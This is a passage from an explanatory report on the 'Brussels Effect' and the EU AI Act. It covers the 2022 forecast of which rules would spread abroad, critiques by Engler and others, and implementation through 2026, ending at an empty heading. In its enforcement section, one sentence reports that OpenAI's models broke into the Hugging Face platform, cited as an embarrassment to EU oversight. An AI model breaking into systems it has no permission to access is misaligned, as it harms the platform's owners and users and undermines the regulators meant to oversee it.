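# The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence: the 2022 forecast of how EU AI rules would spread, and what happened

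## What is the Brussels Effect, and how did the report expect it to work for AI?

The Brussels Effect is the spread of European Union rules beyond the EU's borders. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, introduced the term in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) to describe the EU's power to shape business worldwide without asking other countries to agree, in fields from competition law and privacy to health and the environment. She returned to the idea in a 2020 book of the same name.

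In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), published that August while the EU institutions were still negotiating the text, tentatively concluded that parts of the law would spread beyond the EU, as other EU laws had. Charlotte Siegmann was a predoctoral fellow in economics at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. Markus Anderljung was head of policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the research organisation that published the report.

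*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* uses "Brussels Effect" more broadly than Bradford does, to mean any spread of EU rules, by any route and to any degree. The effect is de facto when companies follow EU rules outside the EU even though no law there requires it, and de jure when another jurisdiction adopts rules because of the EU's.

### Bradford's theory

Bradford describes a race toward stricter rules, the opposite of the race to the bottom that critics of free trade have long feared, in which countries loosen their rules to attract business. She starts from the California Effect, in which firms sometimes build to California's strict consumer and environmental rules for the whole United States because the state's market is so large and a single production line is so much cheaper than several.

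Bradford's *Exporting Standards* (2014) applies this worldwide and sets five conditions. A jurisdiction needs a large market, institutions that can write and enforce rules, and the political will to make them strict. It must also regulate things that cannot move elsewhere. Consumers don't leave when a rule raises prices, but capital can, which is one reason the EU exports food and product rules more easily than it could export a tax on financial trades. Finally, production must be "non-divisible", meaning a firm cannot legally, technically or profitably keep different standards for different markets.

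The Brussels Effect works without treaties or threats. Foreign firms would often prefer a laxer rule, but they comply because losing the European market would cost them more. They don't adapt when Europe matters little to their business. For example, the EU's rules on recyclable parts and heavy metals in cars had almost no influence on US carmakers, which sold virtually no cars in Europe, while Korean and Japanese carmakers with a strong European business adapted.

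In *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview about her book, Bradford (2021) says that non-divisibility "does the most analytical work in the theory". It explains why the same company follows one rule everywhere in some matters and exploits the differences between countries' rules in others. The reason for following one rule may be legal, since two global companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in the next. It may be technical, as when a firm cannot easily separate its data systems by country. It may also be economic, when separation is possible but would sacrifice too much in economies of scale.

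### The GDPR as precedent

In 2019 both Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming president of the European Commission, and the German chancellor Angela Merkel called for a "GDPR for AI". The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018, gives people in the EU rights over the data that organisations hold about them, including the right to have it deleted on request (erasure) and the right to take it elsewhere (portability).

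The United States has no general federal privacy law, yet 58% of popular websites offered US users both rights, according to a 2019 Princeton senior thesis by Jeremy Colvin that Siegmann and Anderljung cite. Some of the pressure to comply with the GDPR came from corporate customers. Microsoft required it of all its suppliers, and multinational clients demanded the same of Australian software firms with no EU customers.

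The other 42% of these sites did not offer both rights to Americans. Large firms also offered different versions of their products inside and outside Europe when it suited them. For example, some of the most criticised parts of WhatsApp's compulsory privacy update of January 2021 applied only to users outside Europe.

Siegmann and Anderljung doubt that the data protection precedent carries over neatly to AI. Two features of data protection rules push companies towards a single global policy, and much AI regulation has them only in part. First, data rules apply at the very start of production, where running two systems is expensive. Second, the GDPR covers organisations anywhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. The proposed AI law had a narrower reach, covering systems sold in the EU or whose output was used there.

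### What the EU proposed in 2021

The forecasts rest on the Commission's draft of April 2021 (the "2021 proposal"), which sorted AI systems into four tiers of risk.

| Risk tier | Examples | Duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Harmful subliminal manipulation; social scoring by public authorities; real-time remote biometric identification by police in public spaces, with exceptions | Ban | €30 million or 6% of global revenue, whichever is higher |
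| High | AI in medical devices, toys and machinery; systems for hiring, credit scoring, school admissions, border control or critical infrastructure | Conformity assessment before sale, covering risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; monitoring after sale | €20 million or 4%; for breaches of the data rules, €30 million or 6% |
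| Limited | Chatbots, deepfakes, emotion recognition | Tell people that they are dealing with AI | €20 million or 4% |
| Minimal | Everything else | None; voluntary codes of conduct | None |

A conformity assessment is a check that a high-risk system meets the requirements. For most uses on the list, the provider could do the check itself and then attach the CE mark, the label already used on toys and electronics in Europe. Remote biometric identification needed an outside assessor, as did products such as medical devices for which safety law already required one.

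The proposal contained no rules for general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform many different tasks. The EU institutions were debating whether to add some when the report came out, and the Act adopted in 2024 includes them.

### Stay or leave, one version or two

When the EU brings in stricter rules than those elsewhere, a company that sells hiring software in Europe, America and Australia, for example, must first decide whether to stay in Europe. If the new costs exceed its European profits, it leaves, and the rules change nothing outside Europe.

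If a company stays in the European market, it has to build a compliant version for its customers there and decide what to sell elsewhere. It can keep selling a non-compliant version in America and Australia, which Siegmann and Anderljung call differentiation, or sell the compliant version there too, which they call non-differentiation. Only non-differentiation produces a de facto effect. In practice, a company decides whether to stay and what to sell elsewhere together, since staying may be worthwhile only if one of these options is profitable.

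### The five factors

Five factors bear on these decisions, and most of them bear on both.

**Market properties.** A firm loses more by leaving the EU when the EU market is large. If that market is also large relative to the rest of the world, the firm gains less from making a separate version for customers elsewhere.

Nobody had a rigorous figure for the EU's share of the AI market, so Siegmann and Anderljung compared three rough ones. The market research firm IDC put European AI spending in 2021 at about $17 billion, or about 20% of an estimated $85 billion worldwide (its "Europe" includes non-members such as Norway and Switzerland). The Commission estimated 22%, assuming that AI resembles software, and the EU's share of world GDP was 15%. Siegmann and Anderljung concluded that the EU's share of the AI market was probably no lower than 15%. Their summary later in the report contradicts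 this by giving a range of 5 to 20% of world AI spending. They do not explain the 5%, so the 15% floor is better supported.

The Commission estimated that only 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market would count as high-risk and so face heavy duties. Market-wide figures matter less to any one firm than Europe's share of sales in its own industry, such as medical scanners.

Whether EU rules spread depends on an industry's structure as well as its size. REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, spread widely because chemical companies operate across the world. EU rules for the metal industry did not, because most metal firms sell within one region. The AI industry as a whole looks more like the chemical industry, but many of the high-risk uses in the proposal were government services, such as policing and border control, where buyers tend to prefer local suppliers. Rules also spread more easily in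 a market with a few dominant firms, since they can more easily converge on the same policy, and none of them loses out to a rival with a cheaper product made to looser standards.

**Stringency.** EU rules must be stricter than other countries' rules on at least one point, or complying with them changes nothing elsewhere. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the US to stay laxer, as it generally had been on consumer and environmental risks since the 1990s. China was harder to predict because it was already regulating recommendation algorithms. It might well regulate private companies more strictly than the EU, but was unlikely to be stricter about its own government's use of AI.

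**Regulatory capacity** covers expertise, consistent rules across the member states, the power to punish violations, and the advantage of moving first. Skilled drafting keeps compliance costs low. Credible enforcement is also needed, because firms that can ignore a rule inside the EU have no reason to follow it outside.

The signs here were mixed. The fines were large and the rules uniform, but the draft required training data to be "free of errors and complete", which is close to impossible for any real dataset, and the Commission expected each member state to hire only 1 to 25 extra people for enforcement. GDPR enforcement also raised some concern. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties found that 98% of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland, where several of the largest tech companies have their European headquarters, remained unresolved.

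Demand is **inelastic** when customers keep buying despite a higher price or a somewhat worse product. Inelastic demand inside the EU gives firms a reason to stay. Outside the EU, it lets them sell the compliant version without losing many customers. Keeping customers is harder there because the compliant product has to compete with non-compliant ones. It helps if buyers abroad see EU compliance as a sign of quality, as Australians and New Zealanders do with the CE mark. Suppliers can also respond to the rules, for instance by launching in other markets first and in Europe later.

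How much this matters depends on the cost of complying. The Commission estimated that its proposal would add 6–10% to the cost of developing a high-risk system. It called this a theoretical maximum because the estimate assumed that firms did not yet meet any of the requirements. A study by Andrea Renda and colleagues, which the Commission had ordered, found added costs of up to 17%.

**The cost of differentiation**, or of keeping two versions of a product, depends mostly on how early in production the versions must diverge. Siegmann and Anderljung call it "early forking" when a firm must split its product at a stage such as data collection or training. If a rule demands more representative training data, the firm may have to gather new data and train a new model, and everything it builds on that model then also needs two versions.

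Forking a product late, after most of it has been built, is cheap. When European rules on driver assistance changed in 2018, Tesla cut back Autopilot in Europe with a software update and didn't change its cars elsewhere. A chatbot provider can meet a disclosure rule by showing one line of text only to visitors from EU IP addresses. Many AI rules could lead to either an early or a late fork. If a little extra training at the end (fine-tuning) or a filter on the output is enough to make a model compliant, the fork comes late, and the case for a single global version weakens.

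A firm also has to consider the cost of extending compliance to customers abroad. Risk management is a mostly fixed cost. Renda and colleagues estimated that a new quality management system would cost €193,000–330,000 to set up and €71,400 a year to maintain, and a firm that has one for Europe can use much of it elsewhere. Human oversight, however, may need more staff for every new market.

The list adapts Bradford's. Siegmann and Anderljung supplement market size with the number of firms and how international they are. They break regulatory capacity and inelasticity into parts, including customers' preference for compliant products. They also turn non-divisibility, which sounds like a yes-or-no property of a product, into a comparison of costs. This makes the theory easier to apply to software, which a firm can nearly always divide at some cost.

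### When one version pays

The comparison can take the form of an inequality. Let R be the revenue outside the EU from the compliant version, and V the variable cost of keeping it compliant there. Let R′ be the revenue outside the EU from a non-compliant version, L the cost of meeting local law with it, and D the cost of keeping a second version at all. The firm sells one version everywhere if

R − V > R′ − L − D

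The fixed cost of EU compliance appears on neither side, because the firm has already paid it by staying in Europe.

An invented example shows how much the firm's choice depends on D, the cost of duplication. Suppose the compliant version would earn 95 abroad and cost 2 to keep compliant, leaving 93. The non-compliant version would earn 100 there, because some customers find it cheaper or better, and cost 1 in local compliance, leaving 99 before D is subtracted. If the two versions fork early and D is 10, the non-compliant version leaves 89, so the firm sells only the compliant one. If they differ only in the interface and D is 0.5, it leaves 98.5, so the firm sells both. The firm sells two versions when D is below 6 and one when it is above.

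The other factors change the same numbers. If the market abroad were ten times larger, with revenues and compliance costs to match, and a second version still cost 10, the compliant version would leave 930 and the non-compliant version 980. The firm would then sell two versions even with early forking, which is why the EU's relative size matters. If instead the market stayed at its original size but foreign customers valued EU compliance, so that the compliant version earned 102, that version would leave 100 and the non-compliant one at most 99. The firm would then sell one version even if a second cost nothing.

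Siegmann and Anderljung make the important simplifying assumption that a product that complies with EU law also complies with every other country's law. If another country's rules conflict with the EU's, a firm may need two versions regardless of how the costs and benefits compare.

### How EU rules enter other countries' laws

Governments' motives are harder to identify than companies'. Two countries may pass similar AI laws because they face the same problem, but Siegmann and Anderljung count a de jure effect only where the EU helped cause the foreign law. The order in which the laws were passed is some evidence of EU influence, but borrowed details are better evidence. In 2012 the privacy scholar Graham Greenleaf examined 33 data protection laws from outside Europe, looking for ten elements that were in the EU's 1995 directive but not in older international privacy agreements. Nineteen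 of the laws contained at least seven of the ten, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

EU rules can reach foreign law through four channels. The simplest is **blueprint adoption**, where a government copies an EU rule because it suits the government's own aims. It may do so before or after seeing how well the rule works. The EU's Product Liability Directive of 1985, on compensation for defective goods, served as a model in more than a dozen countries, including Australia, China, Japan and South Korea. But a copied law can have little effect. Even in the EU, injured consumers rarely relied on the directive in court, and there is little evidence of lawsuits under the foreign copies.

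In the **multilateralism** channel, EU rules spread through international bodies and negotiations. The EU has long had strong influence at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), partly because standard-setting is more centralised in the EU than in America. The campaign group Access Now traced many ideas in the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to ethics guidelines by an EU expert group. Forty-two countries signed those principles, which are not legally binding.

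In the **de facto** channel, companies that already follow EU rules abroad lobby other governments to impose them on their competitors too. Bradford stressed this route in 2014, but Siegmann and Anderljung found only one clear case of it in the literature. European firms under EMAS, an EU scheme for environmental management and public reporting, joined with the green movement to spread its standard, and in 1996 ISO adopted a version as ISO 14001. Even this example is an imperfect match, because EMAS was voluntary and ISO 14001 is an international standard, not a foreign law. After the GDPR, the heads of Apple and Alphabet, Google's parent company, called for similar US legislation, but no federal law had followed by 2022.

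**Conditionality** means that the EU offers other countries something in return for adopting similar rules, usually easier access to its market. Under the GDPR, personal data can flow freely to a country once the Commission has declared that country's data protection adequate. Japan tightened its privacy rules and then received such a decision. The 2021 proposal offered no comparable reward, because it had no procedure for recognising another country's AI law as equivalent.

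## Which rules did the report expect to spread, and who disagreed?

Siegmann and Anderljung found that conditions for a de facto effect were better in the AI industry as a whole than in many of the government and regional uses that the 2021 proposal listed as high-risk, so they made a separate forecast for each part of the proposal.

| Rule or use | De facto effect? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI in products already under safety law, such as medical devices, machinery and toys | Likely, where the requirements are new | Firms tend to make one product for the world, and a second version is expensive |
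| General-purpose models | Likely for some | Training a separate model for Europe costs a lot, but the final law might not cover these models, and late changes might be enough |
| Worker management: hiring, firing, allocating tasks | Plausible | Depends on whether buyers see compliance as a mark of quality, and on how regional the industry is |
| Biometric identification and categorisation; legal technology | Perhaps | Sellers of contentious products need trust, which EU compliance might provide |
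| Government and regional uses: policing, education, critical infrastructure, credit scoring | Unlikely | Suppliers are often local, or products already differ by country |
| Ban on manipulation | Perhaps | Matters only if the ban reaches recommendation algorithms and they need deep changes |
| Bans on social scoring and real-time biometric identification | Unlikely | They apply mainly to governments, though they could make such products embarrassing to sell abroad |
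| Transparency duties | "Likely for some" in one passage, "very weak" in another | Disclosure is cheap to offer everywhere, and just as cheap to offer only in the EU |

### Products, models and workplaces

Medical devices are the clearest case. American and European firms dominate the industry, and they usually design one product to satisfy both EU and US regulators, whose rules are the strictest. Much of the development cost goes to studies to prove that a device is safe and effective, and a firm with two versions might have to run those studies twice. Machinery is less certain because its buyers are often manufacturers, who could move production to a country with looser rules. The proposal left cars and aircraft to their own safety laws, but Siegmann and Anderljung expected a de facto effect for them too if the EU later wrote the same requirements into those laws.

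The forecast for general-purpose models depended on a rule that did not yet exist. In May 2022 France, which then chaired the Council of the EU (the body that represents member states' governments), proposed that these systems meet some of the high-risk requirements if other companies might use them for high-risk purposes. Siegmann and Anderljung thought such a rule would plausibly spread through some of the large developers.

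Customers might demand compliance even without such a rule. For example, a recruitment firm that used a language model to summarise applicants' answers would have to document how the model was trained, and would need the developer's help to do so. Other requirements concern how the system behaves. If the firm could meet those by fine-tuning the model or filtering its output, the developer could leave the underlying model alone. Developers could also stay out of high-risk markets. At the time, OpenAI's guidelines for its language model GPT-3 ruled out using it to help decide who gets credit, a job or housing.

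Siegmann and Anderljung said they were unsure whether the rules for worker management systems would spread. Bad publicity, such as the news that Amazon's software for screening CVs favoured men, might push companies towards the strictest standard. But compliance might make the software less effective, and employers may already train separate models for different countries, since the traits of a successful employee can vary between them.

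The entry for legal technology is odd, because the proposal covered AI that assists courts, not software for private law firms. The report expected law firms to want the strictest available standard even where it didn't bind them.

A ban usually has no de facto effect because the company withdraws the product from Europe. The ban on manipulation was a possible exception. If it covered the algorithms that choose what people see on social media, companies would have to fundamentally redesign them to stay in Europe, and might then use the new design everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that such broad wording would survive the negotiations.

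### Which duties travel best

Siegmann and Anderljung thought the duties for high-risk systems most likely to spread were risk management, documentation, accuracy, robustness (coping with errors and unfamiliar conditions) and cybersecurity.

Risk management is cheap to extend to other markets because its cost is mostly fixed. It could also spread indirectly, because a company that discovers a fault in its European product has reason to suspect the same fault in its American one, and a US court might hold that knowledge against it. Siegmann and Anderljung noted that this legal risk could instead lead a company to separate its products and risk teams, so that a fault found in Europe would not implicate the rest of its business.

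Documentation is easy to reuse. Once a company has written down what a system is for, how accurate it is and where it tends to fail, few customers elsewhere will object to receiving the same information. Requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity spread through changes to the model itself. Engineers who test a model against deliberate attacks find weaknesses that exist in every market, and if they fix the underlying model, customers outside Europe benefit too.

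The data rules could spread or stay in Europe. A requirement for representative training data would force a company to split its EU and non-EU versions early in development, which favours one global version. However, the proposal also required developers to take account of the "specific geographical" setting in which a system would operate. If regulators read this as a duty to train on European data, companies would have to build a separate European model, and the rule would not spread. Siegmann and Anderljung include data rules in one list of the requirements likely to spread but omit them from another.

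### Foreign laws

Siegmann and Anderljung found foreign governments even harder to predict than companies. They thought blueprint adoption was the most likely channel, followed by international bodies, and gave the least weight to conditionality. They noted that the EU might have less influence over AI standards than it has had over other standards, because the US and China were now competing to shape them. They expected companies to lobby for EU-style laws abroad but were unsure it would work.

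The report most expected other countries to borrow the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which it said could become a "gold standard" for responsible AI. Countries may disagree about which systems are risky, but all of them have to decide what the developer of a risky system must do. Trade also favours shared requirements, because conflicting ones hurt a company that sells in two markets. It matters much less to the company whether one AI regulator or several sector regulators enforce them. The Act's structure therefore seemed less likely to spread than its requirements, and Britain and Brazil were already leaning towards regulation sector by sector.

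The most likely adopters were countries that trade heavily with the EU, especially smaller ones without large AI companies to oppose the rules. Brazil showed early signs of interest. The lower-house member responsible for an AI bill there called the EU's efforts the main inspiration for the proposed changes.

China came next, ahead of the US. It had often copied EU rules, such as those on chemicals, competition and the labelling of genetically modified food. But it already had its own rules on recommendation algorithms and draft rules on deepfakes, so it had less to borrow, and Siegmann and Anderljung did not expect it to copy limits on government surveillance.

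Siegmann and Anderljung thought US states were much more likely to follow the EU than Congress, which had rarely done so. California had already passed a privacy law similar to the GDPR. If several states adopted EU-style AI rules, US companies might lobby for a single federal law, and they considered this perhaps the most plausible route to such a law. They would give the EU less credit if chatbot disclosure rules spread, because California had already passed such a rule in 2018.

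The report also expected the EU to have more influence than its rivals. A "Washington Effect" seemed unlikely because the US would probably not pass stricter rules than Europe. A "Beijing Effect" on companies would be harder to produce because many firms already make separate products for China, though Chinese exports might carry some rules abroad. Governments that share the Chinese Communist Party's aims might also copy its laws.

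### How precise the forecasts were

Siegmann and Anderljung expressed their confidence in these forecasts through words such as "likely", "plausibly" and "perhaps", and through deeper or lighter shades of blue in their summary table, but gave no probabilities or deadlines. Many of the forecasts concern only "some" systems or "parts of" the Act, so a few compliant products could fulfil them. Others depend on a condition, such as EU rules becoming a gold standard, but include no test for whether it has been met.

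The report's wording also varies between sections. Biometric systems are a "perhaps" in the table above but among the most likely cases in the report's introduction. For transparency duties, the table has two verdicts and the summary has a third, a "modest chance". Later events can show that a forecast was wrong about the direction, but not whether "likely" should have meant 60% or 90%.

### Engler's narrower forecast

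Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published a more skeptical assessment two months before the report came out. In *The EU AI Act will have global impact, but a limited Brussels Effect* (Brookings, 2022), he disagreed with EU policymakers who wanted to pass the law quickly to set a world standard. He defined the Brussels Effect more narrowly than Siegmann and Anderljung did, as the EU unilaterally setting worldwide rules through the appeal of its 450 million consumers.

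Engler agreed that many foreign makers of regulated products would adapt to the Act, because running one production line saves them money. But he doubted that the EU would write the rules alone. He expected foreign exporters and governments to lobby over the details, and the European standards bodies that turn the Act's general duties into technical specifications work closely with their international counterparts. This outside influence shrinks the Brussels Effect as Engler defines it, but not under the broader definition, because EU rules that foreigners helped to write can still change products abroad.

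For hiring, education and other services, Engler distinguished between international platforms and local software. LinkedIn runs one worldwide network, and its algorithms for recommending job candidates learn from all of it, so changes made for Europe would tend to affect everyone. A developer that builds CV-screening models for individual employers, however, already makes separate models for different jobs, and possibly for different languages and regions, so it could apply the EU's rules only to the European ones. Engler thought such a developer might keep performance logs everywhere, since the logging software is easy to reuse, but would probably not pay for human oversight where no law required it.

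Siegmann and Anderljung largely agreed with Engler, but added that even LinkedIn could limit some changes to Europe, such as human oversight or anything it could achieve by fine-tuning or filtering a model. Engler therefore expected a somewhat stronger effect on platforms than they did.

Engler and the report's authors, Siegmann and Anderljung, disagreed explicitly about chatbot disclosure. Engler expected most websites to tell visitors worldwide that they were talking to an AI, because adding the notice is trivial and nobody would build a separate chatbot for Europeans. He made an exception for phone apps, which companies often already produce country by country. Siegmann and Anderljung replied that a website can show the notice only to visitors from the EU, so worldwide disclosure depends on whether customers elsewhere value it. Their argument is better on cost, so Engler's forecast needs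 another reason for companies to prefer one version, such as simplicity or a wish to avoid accusations of a double standard.

### The debate of November 2022

Engler and Anderljung compared their views in an online debate that November. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, then a think tank in Berlin, published a transcript in English, *Transkript zur SNV Policy Debatte "Der Brüssel-Effekt"*. Anderljung suggested that the two might agree on everything except how to summarise it, and much of the discussion supports him.

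Both expected makers of medical devices to avoid separate versions. Engler stressed that the US is the largest producer of medical technology and the EU its biggest export market, so American firms help to shape European standards as well as comply with them. He also thought that the EU's recent overhaul of its medical device law would affect the industry more than the AI Act. He said it was "a definitional issue" whether the result still counted as a Brussels Effect. Both men also thought that EU rules would probably spread if Uber used one algorithm to assign rides in many markets, and probably wouldn't if it already used different ones, but neither knew which it did.

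Engler and Anderljung disagreed more sharply about general-purpose models. Engler called the Council's draft rules "deeply confused". He argued that the draft had no workable definition of these models and abandoned the principle of regulating AI according to the risk of each use. He wanted most of the responsibility to fall on the company that puts a model to a high-risk use, and he wanted the developer to be required to give that company the information it needs. Anderljung thought the draft was moving in the right direction, because many products may depend on one model and a developer with weak cybersecurity can endanger all of them. But he conceded that "general purpose" was probably the wrong target, and that a model's place in the supply chain mattered more.

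Both opposed rushing the law through to be first. Anderljung argued that haste could be a mistake even for someone who wanted a Brussels Effect, because no rival was close to passing anything comparable and the EU could take its time.

### Spreading the wrong thing

In *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024), Marco Almada and Anca Radu, legal scholars at the European University Institute in Florence, also expected a limited effect. They thought it would be strongest for high-risk systems and for the most powerful general-purpose models, which the law by then covered. But they raised a different objection, that the Act could spread and still weaken the values the EU wanted to promote.

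The EU has no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, so it based the Act mainly on its power to regulate the single market and borrowed the methods of product safety law. Under that law, risk is the probability of a harm multiplied by its severity. This formula works well for a machine that might injure its operator but less well for violations of rights, because some violations are hard to measure and others build up from many small practices that each do little damage.

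According to Almada and Radu, companies and the public may take conformity with EU standards as proof that a system respects people's rights. Developers would then give less attention to whatever the standards leave out. Governments that copy the AI Act could import the same gaps. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, was planning a treaty on AI that might have filled some of these gaps, but the EU was pressing the negotiators to model it on the Act.

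Almada and Radu consider the danger from copied laws smaller than the danger from corporate practice, because most other governments are free of the EU's legal limits and can add their own protections. Siegmann and Anderljung had already cited criticism of the product safety approach and concluded that the EU should take more care over a law that might spread. The side-effect argument therefore leaves their forecast largely intact, but it challenges the assumption, common in Brussels, that the spread of EU rules also spreads EU values.

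Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin doubts that other countries can easily copy the Act. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, reports that he thinks the Act is too complex because it combines product safety audits, fundamental rights tests and voluntary codes in a single law. This counts strongly against the Act as a ready-made template, but less against the 2022 forecast, which expected governments to borrow the duties for high-risk systems and fit them into their own laws.

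Others made predictions after the Act became law. In *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024), the American group Center for AI Policy expected large US companies to stay in Europe and generally to comply with the Act even in the US. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* examined the AI market and the text of the Act, and concluded instead that Bradford's theory may overestimate the law's influence.

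### Would a strong effect be desirable?

When their report came out, Siegmann and Anderljung were perhaps 75% confident that a stronger Brussels Effect would be desirable. They argued that it could be one of the main forces against a regulatory race to the bottom.

"The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence" described three ways to influence the outcome: improve the rules, help them spread, or hinder their spread. It expressed more confidence about the first than the second, and expected improving the rules to do more good. It suggested that two decisions still open in 2022 were especially important: whether the Act would cover general-purpose systems, and how the European standards bodies would translate the Act's requirements into practice.

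## Have companies applied the EU's AI rules outside the EU?

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 with duties for general-purpose AI models, which the 2021 proposal had left out. The technical standards for high-risk systems were late, and in 2026 the EU postponed the rules that rely on them. As of December 2026, companies must follow the rules on general-purpose models, transparency and banned practices, but not yet those for hiring software and medical devices, which much of the 2022 forecast was about.

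### What the law now requires

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, give technical information to companies that build products on it, adopt a policy for respecting EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, the large-scale dangers of very capable or widely used models. The Act presumes such risks in any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These rules include both the information for downstream companies that Engler asked for in the 2022 debate and the duties for developers that Anderljung asked for.

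The adopted Act also bans eight practices, up from four in the 2021 proposal. The additions include emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet for photos to build facial recognition databases. The maximum fine rose from 6% to 7% of worldwide revenue. The requirement that training data be "free of errors and complete", which was nearly impossible to meet, now applies only "to the best extent possible".

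In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify EU digital law. Its AI part became law in July 2026 as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which attributes the delay to late standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

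| Rules | Apply from | Can the forecast be tested yet? |
|---|---|---|
| Eight original bans | 2 February 2025 | In principle, though Siegmann and Anderljung expected little effect |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Chatbot notices and deepfake labels | 2 August 2026 | Barely |
| Machine-readable marks in AI-generated content | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Barely, and the 2021 proposal had no such rule |
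| Ban on AI systems that make sexual deepfakes without consent or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 | No, and the 2021 proposal had no such rule |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit scoring and border control | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | Only through early preparation |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices and toys | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | Only through early preparation |

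In May 2026 the Commission reviewed the AI Act's bans, which are among its oldest rules, and concluded that it was too early to judge how they were working, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

The Omnibus changed the substance of the high-risk rules as well as their dates. An AI component now counts as a safety component only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce a danger, so software that merely makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count. Machinery is now largely outside the AI Act, and the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law by August 2028. Siegmann and Anderljung had considered the same approach for cars and aircraft.

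A grace period will also slow any effect on products. If a company has sold a model of medical scanner in the EU before the rules apply, it can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Manufacturers will therefore not have to redesign all their existing products in 2028, and any spread to other markets will probably be gradual, as they release new or redesigned products.

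The EU never adopted a planned companion law on AI liability, so companies have no such rule to apply outside the EU. The Commission proposed the AI liability directive in September 2022, a month after Siegmann and Anderljung published their report, to help people sue over harm from AI. It would have let courts presume that a company's fault caused the damage unless the company showed otherwise, and order the company to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* dates the formal withdrawal to October 2025.

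### General-purpose models

The main evidence on general-purpose models concerns the voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is only for developers of models with systemic risk. Companies that sign the Code have a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act.

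Euronews (2025) reported 26 initial signatories to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI on 1 August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and must show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

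Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, though it still has to obey the AI Act. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and included "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to TechRepublic's *Europe's New AI Rulebook*.

A signature is weak evidence of a de facto effect, because the Act already binds these companies in Europe. What they do with the models they sell elsewhere, and why, is better evidence.

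Safety testing carries over easily to other markets, because a developer that sells the same model in Europe and America only has to test it for dangerous capabilities once. Keeping a separate, untested model for Americans would mean early forking, in which the developer pays for a second training run to avoid the relatively small cost of testing.

The EU's causal role is much less clear. Anthropic published its first safety framework, a policy on which dangers to test for and how to respond, in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, all before the Act entered into force and more than a year before the Code. OpenAI had also published a "system card" on the risks of its GPT-4 model in March 2023. Days before enforcement began, OpenAI explained how its safety, security and transparency work aligned with the Code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices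 with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*), but much of that work was older than the Code.

The Code may still matter, because signatories can't abandon their safety frameworks as easily when competition intensifies. But that effect is hard to separate from the effect of California law, which now also requires large developers to publish such frameworks.

The Act influences training more directly through copyright. Its recitals, the explanatory text before the articles, say that a provider selling a model in the EU needs a policy for respecting EU copyright law wherever the training took place. If a European publisher has validly opted out of having its texts mined for data, a developer can't avoid the opt-out by training the model in Texas. Nearly everything built on a model inherits its training data, so a developer that removes the publisher's texts removes them for customers everywhere. Siegmann and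 Anderljung expected this mechanism to be strong, though here the law itself covers training abroad and leaves less to the company's choice.

The Act's requirement to publish training-data summaries can have little effect outside the EU if companies don't comply with it even in Europe. In the Commission's template, companies list their main sources of data, including the most heavily used websites. Readers anywhere can use a summary once it is online, so companies have little reason to write a separate version for Europe. But Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* reported that, before enforcement began, some large developers had published only a paragraph or two about their data, far less than the Act requires. It suggested that they were taking advantage of the year in which the duty applied but the Commission could not yet enforce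 it. Models already on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

This fits the 2022 report's emphasis on credible enforcement. Enforcement has only recently started. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models, sent providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

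In an earlier incident that embarrassed the EU, OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. National authorities are further behind. By March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would act as their contact point, though the deadline was August 2025. Both details come from *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report by Gao Ya (高雅, 2026) for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

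### Labels and watermarks

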